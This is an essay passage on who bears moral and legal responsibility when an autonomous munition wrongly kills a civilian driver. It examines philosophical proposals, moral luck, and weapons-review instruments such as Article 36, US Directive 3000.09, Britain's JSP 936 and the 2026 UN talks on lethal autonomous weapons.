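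Almost any weapon might surprise its makers, so that possibility alone does not make it a fault to use one. The ICRC's proposed ban covers only weapons that people do not sufficiently understand. Even with a weapon they do sufficiently understand, people still have reason to take precautions that work against any kind of failure, such as keeping the munition away from roads. Officers who could easily have kept it away from roads but did not are to blame for taking a needless risk, even though they knew nothing about tarpaulins. This charge also fails if the radars were on the road and the army had no safer way to attack them.

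### Accepting blame in advance

Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but think a president or general could volunteer to accept what they call "blank check" responsibility for everything the weapons do. The volunteer would also receive the praise when the weapons did well. If nobody of sufficient rank was willing, they think the army should not use the weapons.

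They compare the officer to a ship's captain, who takes the blame for the crew's conduct even when nobody can trace it to anything the captain did. They admit that their proposal works like scapegoating, since it holds a person responsible for a harm without any causal link. But they think the officer's free and informed consent removes the unfairness. The officer would also have a strong motive to check the weapon beforehand.

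Consent can justify removing a captain from command after a disaster, if the captain accepted command on these terms. Imprisonment, which Champagne and Tonkens also mention, is harder to defend. A mother may sincerely offer to serve her son's sentence, but a court would be wrong to accept, because her offer doesn't make her guilty. In the same way, signing a document before the launch obliges an officer to answer to the family, and perhaps to resign, but an officer who then does everything properly deserves no more blame for the death than one who never signed.

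This kind of consent also differs from consent in medical research, which Champagne and Tonkens cite. A volunteer in a drug trial accepts a danger to herself, whereas the officer accepts a danger to his career, and the people who could be killed are drivers who agreed to nothing.

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed a stricter version in 2022. They reject responsibility based on rank alone, because it need not reflect what the person intended or did. Instead, the designers, developers and officers would each take a "moral gambit". Knowing that the weapon may do something unforeseen, they would accept moral responsibility for that too, as a judgement on their own character, and nobody could order them to do so.

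Taddeo and Blanchard allow this only for non-lethal weapons, because with lethal ones people would be gambling with other people's lives. This includes the lives of enemy soldiers, who can expect that anyone who kills them will do so deliberately and not by losing a bet. Taddeo and Blanchard classify weapons by purpose, so one that an army uses only to disable equipment could count as non-lethal. The munition targets radar vehicles, but these have crews, and a drone that explodes on them will foreseeably kill people, so it should count as lethal. For the valley, then, their proposal leads to Sparrow's conclusion that the army should not launch.

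If the gamble was wrong, the officer deserves blame for taking it, whether or not they promised to accept responsibility. If it was justified, the promise doesn't put the officer at fault. The promise is useful mainly because it makes people think about the risk and lets the family know whom to ask. It also depends on somebody enforcing it. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon called it a tragic mistake and punished nobody.

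Strict enforcement could push officers towards less accurate missiles, and so might paying only for the munition's errors. Any promise to pay should therefore cover both weapons.

### Two engineers, one death

Suppose two engineers at different companies test equally carefully and choose the same threshold. One munition encounters the lorry with the loose tarpaulin and kills its driver, while the other never encounters one like it. Philosophers have discussed cases like this as "moral luck" since 1976, when Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel published papers under that title. Most people believe nobody deserves blame for things outside their control, yet they blame a careless motorist who kills a child much more than an equally careless one who gets home safely.

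Neither of the two careful engineers did anything wrong, so there is no fault that the death could make worse. Luck poses a harder problem when there was an earlier fault, as with the two engineers who hid identical defects. Michael Zimmerman suggested in 2002 that in such cases the person whose act kills is responsible for more things, but is not more blameworthy. On his view, only one of these two engineers is to blame for a death, but both are equally blameworthy.

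If 100 commanders each send the munition with the known error rate over a busy road for six hours, about 26 will kill at least one driver and the rest will kill nobody. They all took the same risk, so if it was unjustified and the army disciplines only the 26, chance determines whom it punishes.

David Lewis offered a partial defence of this in 1989, arguing that punishing people more heavily when their wrongdoing succeeds amounts to a lottery in which every wrongdoer runs the same risk of the heavier penalty. The commanders would face equal risks, but the lottery is fair only if they all did wrong by launching. Under blank-check responsibility, it would punish some blameless officers at random, and signing would not make them guilty. An army that wants to deter unjustified launches would do better to discipline all 100 commanders, which it can do without waiting for a death.

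Luck can still change what someone ought to do afterwards. Williams described a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. The driver will feel what Williams called "agent-regret", which is different from a bystander's sorrow, and people would think less of him if he didn't. The engineer whose munition killed a driver is in a similar position. *The Accountability Horizon* cites the philosopher Goetze's proposal that people can be responsible for an AI system through "moral entanglement" with it, even if they are not at fault. On such a view, she ought to meet the driver's family if they wish, explain how the software failed, and help to correct it. The other engineer has no such duties to that family, although she made the same choice and neither of them deserves blame.

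## How do armed forces and states assign responsibility in advance?

Armed forces and governments have several ways to record tests and approvals and to settle beforehand who must do what. The engineer whose munition killed the driver can explain the failure to the driver's family only if somebody kept such records. An instrument fixes responsibility firmly if it names a person, gives that person a definite duty and sets a consequence for neglecting it. Most existing instruments meet only some of these conditions.

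### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies while the state studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon, so it can begin before the weapon is built, and it covers weapons bought abroad. Reviewers usually check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one does blinding lasers, and whether it would by its nature cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. For an autonomous weapon, they also have to ask whether people could obey the rules on attacks while relying on its software.

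According to the ICRC's commentary on the protocol, the state has to consider the weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. The outcome of the review therefore depends heavily on how the request describes that use. If the request describes a munition for attacking radars in empty desert, desert tests are good evidence and the lawyers can approve it. If it describes a munition for any region, the lawyers should ask about traffic. Any condition they attach, such as keeping the munition away from open roads, protects drivers only if engineers build it into the software or a commander reads it before launch.

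A legal review becomes out of date when the weapon changes. In its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS called on states to review any modification with a significant impact on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. According to the United Nations transcript, the British delegate proposed the word "material" in the group's final week, saying it was more familiar in legal reviews. The chair then used "material" throughout the text because he found "substantially" ambiguous.

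The word "material" does not settle which changes to trained software count. If the company fixes the known defect by adding recordings of crane lorries and retraining, the new version may handle the cranes correctly but start mistaking some other vehicle for a radar, so the repair itself needs checking. A technician who lowers the match threshold changes only one number but alters the risk to every driver. It is better to judge a change by whether the old test results still predict what the weapon will do than by its size.

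That test would be easier to apply if testers saved the sensor recordings and the score that the software gave each vehicle. They could use the scores to work out the error rate at a lower threshold without driving anything past the sensors again, and they could run the recordings through a retrained version overnight. But engineers who keep adjusting the software until it passes on the same recordings will learn little about how it handles other vehicles. Fresh trials avoid this problem, but it takes 3,000 of them to show that a version's error rate is below one in 1,000. A company that updated its software every two weeks would need 78,000 trials a year.

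Simulation is the obvious way to reduce that number, but governments disagreed about it too. Australia, Mexico and Ukraine wanted the text to call for realistic simulations, while Britain wanted them only "when necessary", since other evidence might be enough. Britain's argument is reasonable for simple weapons. But a simulation of recognition software tests only the vehicles and conditions its designers thought to include, so it would miss an unforeseen problem such as a loose tarpaulin.

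Few states are known to review weapons systematically. Researchers have usually estimated about twenty, although more than 170 states have joined the protocol. Any estimate is rough because the protocol does not require states to publish their reviews or even to report that they hold them. Membership is also a poor guide to which states review weapons. Ukraine's delegate told the expert group that some states outside the protocol have effective procedures and some members have none. The United States, which never joined, has required reviews since 1974.

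Article 36 places the duty of review on the state and lets it choose the reviewers. A state that skips the review breaks the treaty, but no official faces a penalty under the protocol. States that buy weapons abroad also depend on what the seller gives them. Just before the group adopted its report, Turkey said for the United Nations record that nothing in the report should require states to share "proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets". A reviewer could manage without the source code, but not without a list of the vehicles that the software had confused with radars, and a company might well call that list proprietary too.

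### The American directive

Directive 3000.09 contains the Pentagon's main rules on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023, and Sari still relied on the 2023 version in 2026. The directive requires developers to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", and Pentagon officials have long said that the right level depends on the weapon and the circumstances.

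The testing rules are more specific. Developers have to show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It must complete its engagements within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. After software changes, testers must check that the safety features have not got worse. The munition in the valley could meet the time and area requirement by shutting down after six hours, but the commander would still have to decide whether six hours is sensible over a road.

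Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development begins and again before the armed forces receive them. The first approval must come from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The officials must confirm, among other things, that the weapon has passed its tests and that lawyers have reviewed it. The rules exempt some weapons, including those that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks while an operator supervises them. The deputy secretary can waive the senior approval when there is an urgent military need, but not the legal review.

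The directive comes closer than Article 36 to naming a person, because it lists the offices, so an inquiry could find out who held them and what they had signed. It would help less in the known-defect case, because three very busy Pentagon officials would read a summary, which might report the overall error rate and omit the crane lorries. The directive also requires people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon to do so with appropriate care and within the law, but this requirement does not cover the company's engineers. Sari notes that the directive defines even "operator" narrowly, as "[a] person who operates a platform or weapon system".

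An officer who ignored the directive might face discipline for neglecting a duty, but the directive sets no penalty of its own. A future deputy secretary could also revise it without asking Congress, which makes it easy to update as technology changes but also easy to weaken.

### Named officers in Britain

In November 2024 the British Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, mandatory rules for its staff on dependable AI. The ministry's main organisations must appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers, who oversee whether their AI projects follow the ministry's ethical principles. One of those principles requires staff to establish clearly which people are responsible for an AI system's outcomes at every stage of its life. The rules cover many uses besides weapons, such as planning maintenance and sorting documents.

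The British rules improve on the American approvals by keeping the officer responsible after the weapon enters service. However, one senior officer may oversee dozens of projects and will probably never hear of a crane lorry. The officer can insist that every project has a named owner and a way to report defects. That is useful, but the project's owner is the person most likely to prevent the driver's death, and naming one senior officer does not identify her.

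On 2 September 2006 a British RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire after refuelling in the air over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people on board died. Between 2001 and 2005, staff from the Ministry of Defence and two companies had prepared a safety case, a document meant to show that the aircraft was acceptably safe, but it missed the danger that caused the fire. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have prevented the disaster, and he criticised ten people by name.

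The ministry then set up a new aviation safety authority and a system of "duty holders", named officers who are personally accountable for the risk to life from the aircraft they oversee and can ground them if it is too high. A duty holder for the munition would have to accept its known error rate in writing, for stated places and periods, and could withdraw it if drivers were reported killed. However, duty holders deal mainly with the safety of crews and the public, not of the people an attack endangers, and nobody was convicted over the Nimrod. The system still shows that an armed force can make a named person accountable for a technical risk without halting its work.

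### Responsibility by design

The Dutch government launched the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, a group of experts, after an international summit in 2023. In its September 2025 report, *Responsible by Design*, the commission called for legal and ethical requirements to shape military AI from the start, instead of leaving lawyers to examine a finished product, and for people to keep checking that the system meets them throughout its life.

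For the munition, this would mean that the officials who write the first requirement consider civilian traffic when they ask for a weapon that works without a radio link, and that the people who choose the training recordings know what the law on attacks requires. By the time legal reviewers see the weapon, changing either decision is expensive, and the reviewers are under pressure to approve what the state has already paid for.

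The report is advice, so a government can ignore it without breaking any rule. The report's main value lies in what officials later write into contracts and regulations. The phrase "responsible by design" could mislead. Engineers can design a weapon so that people can predict its behavior, stop it and reconstruct what it did, but responsibility belongs to the people who did or did not do these things.

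### What states agreed at the United Nations

The member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons in 2019, two of which concern responsibility directly. Under the first, people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and states should consider this across the weapon's entire life cycle. Under the second, states must ensure accountability for "developing, deploying and using" such weapons, including by operating them within "a responsible chain of human command and control".

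The expert group's December 2025 draft kept much of this language and expanded it into a longer list of duties. States, parties to a conflict and individuals would remain responsible "for their decisions with regard to LAWS" throughout the weapons' life cycle. States should provide clear displays, written guidance and training that covers a weapon's limitations. They must act to prevent and suppress violations and have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents.

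The draft clause on individual accountability dropped the 2019 principles' mention of developing weapons, a change that matters for engineers. It covered "means or methods of warfare involving the use of LAWS". In the final week Ukraine's delegate suggested either limiting the clause explicitly to use or adding accountability for "development, acquisition, and use". He did not press the addition because he thought the clause on legal reviews already covered those duties. He was not quite right, because a legal review obliges the state to examine the weapon, whereas the expanded clause would have concerned the people who made it.

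On 3 September 2026 the chair amended the clauses on suppressing violations and investigating incidents to reflect states' different legal obligations, according to that day's United Nations transcript. He also cut the clause on investigations to its essence so that it would not interfere in "internal matters". The group adopted its report the next day. The remaining clauses still include measures on responsibility and accountability but, like the definition, they do not bind states. Turkey also stated for the record that words such as "must" only restated each state's existing obligations.

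The chair also removed a clause. In the December draft, states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody could use in compliance with IHL. This was the only prohibition in the draft that applied directly to manufacture, as the others concerned use. The chair explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion. Ukraine had earlier asked whether the clause was meant to be as absolute as the bans on weapons of mass destruction, and if not, what standard it would create.

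A week after the adoption, Austria told the preparatory committee of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the outcome was "quite below our expectations". It complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The lost manufacturing clause would not have helped the lorry driver, because an army could lawfully use the munition over an empty plateau. A duty to disclose known defects would have helped him, but the December draft did not contain one.

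Before the session, the ICRC had urged states to keep the definition, the existing prohibitions, the measures on human judgement and control, and the requirements for testing and predictability. It also asked them to add a ban on autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence or whose target profile represents people, and to restore a limit, dropped from the text since December, that would restrict all other autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the ICRC's blog on 3 December, argued again for a ban on anti-personnel systems. Neither change would have covered the strike in the valley, where the profile represented a vehicle and the intended targets were radars.

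The testing requirements are more relevant to design time. The ICRC wanted the text to require that a weapon's functioning be traceable, but the British delegate objected that people might misunderstand the word. She explained that engineers usually use it to mean that a system's history, its data and the logic behind an output can be reconstructed, not that a weapon can be traced back to an accountable decision-maker. Both kinds of record are necessary. An inquiry into the driver's death could learn from the technical record that the recordings used to develop the software included hardly any crane lorries, but it would still need to know who had approved those recordings.

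### The November 2026 review conference

The adopted elements went to the conference that reviews the convention every five years. Campaigners and many governments hoped the conference would begin treaty negotiations. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, 66 of them members of the convention. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) described the text as falling short of the progress made in the talks but a good enough foundation.

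Seven countries from different regions proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that on 23 October the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. The following week, 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on the subject.

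The convention works by consensus, so a large majority was not enough. Russia had told the preparatory committee that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that states should choose their own methods of human control. According to CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel weakened the agreement, which left open whether future measures would be binding. The experts can keep drafting until 2028, but they have no mandate to negotiate a protocol. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reported that they will recommend whether the result should be legally binding.

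Until then, most duties assigned before a weapon is used will come from national rules. The instruments compare as follows on whether they specify a person, a duty and a consequence.

| Instrument | Person | Duty | Consequence of neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 review | None, since the state chooses its reviewers | Determine whether using the weapon would be unlawful | The state breaches the treaty |
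| US Directive 3000.09 | Three senior officials at each approval | Confirm tests, legal review and human judgement | Ordinary discipline, with no penalty of its own |
| Britain's JSP 936 | A senior officer in each main organisation | Oversee whether AI projects follow the principles | Internal discipline |
| *Responsible by Design* | None | Advice on every stage | None |
| UN elements of 2026 | None, only states and individuals in general | Mostly existing law, training and reviews | None of its own |

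### Do more duties mean less responsibility?

A good argument for giving people duties at every stage is that no single person knows enough to take all the precautions. The company knows how the software fails, headquarters knows the region, and the commander knows what is in the target area that day. Hughes, a scholar of the law on autonomous weapons, argues that human control over them is layered, with different people exercising it at different times. On this view, a weapon can be under human control even if there is no operator at the moment of the strike.

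Layers of review are also a familiar way to prevent accidents. If three reviewers work independently and each misses one defect in ten, all three will miss only one in a thousand. But if the legal reviewers, headquarters and the commander all rely on the same test report from the company, they will all miss any defect that the report omits. Their three signatures then give about as much protection as one, but look like three checks. The layers are worth having only if each reviewer checks something the others did not, as when headquarters compares the list of test vehicles with the traffic on the roads.

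In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say, even in principle, who is morally responsible for the result. The same problem applies to the company, the reviewers, headquarters and the commander, who all knew the munition's error rate.

Sharing duties among four parties does not reduce each one's blame to a quarter. Suppose two nurses both notice that a bottle has the wrong label, each assumes that the other will report it, and a patient dies. Either could have saved him by speaking, and neither is less guilty because the other was also silent. The same holds for a chief engineer and a director who both read the test report and say nothing. Spreading duties dilutes responsibility when their wording is so vague that nobody can say who failed, as in "Everyone must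 consider the risk to civilians." A duty such as "The chief engineer must send the army every confusion found in testing within thirty days" avoids this problem, however many other people also have duties.

In *Box V* (2026), a March statement to the expert group, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots objected instead to the phrase "chain of human command and control", because such chains "will and must always be human". Including the word "human" might suggest that another kind could exist. The coalition's speaker added that accountability is possible only where people have meaningful control over the weapon.

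Her second point is stronger. A chain of command ensures that somebody gave the order, but not that this person understood the weapon or could stop it. Almost any organised army could say that it operates its munitions within a responsible chain, even munitions with no radio link. The Asser Institute's account of León Castellanos-Jankiewicz's argument describes a swarm of ten autonomous drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut in Ukraine. A drone maker said of such an attack, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". The order was presumably easy to trace, but tracing it would have done little to help any civilian in the area.

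Control also weakens with time, even within a perfect chain. According to another United Nations transcript, Ireland's delegate told the expert group that the operator's assessment of targets degrades the longer a system operates, and called this a serious concern for accountability. On that reasoning, an officer who sets a six-hour limit should have to justify the last hour separately from the first, because an officer who saw an empty road at noon knows much less about it at five.

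The chain-of-command wording also leaves out the people who build the weapon. In the last week of the talks, Britain asked for guidance and training to reach everyone in the chain, "in particular for those operating" the weapons. The chief engineer is not in any army's chain of command, so even a chain that worked perfectly would not have obliged her to pass on what she knew about the crane lorries.

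Governments can assign responsibility to the chief engineer through a purchase contract, without a treaty. The army could require her to sign a list of every type of vehicle that the software had confused with a radar, and to update it after each retraining. In the United States, the False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 against suppliers who were cheating the Union Army, already covers false statements in such a list. Anyone who knowingly makes a false statement to get paid by the government can owe three times the government's losses, plus penalties. If the engineer knowingly left out the crane lorries, she and the company could be liable as soon as the army had paid for the munitions, even if no lorry was ever hit.
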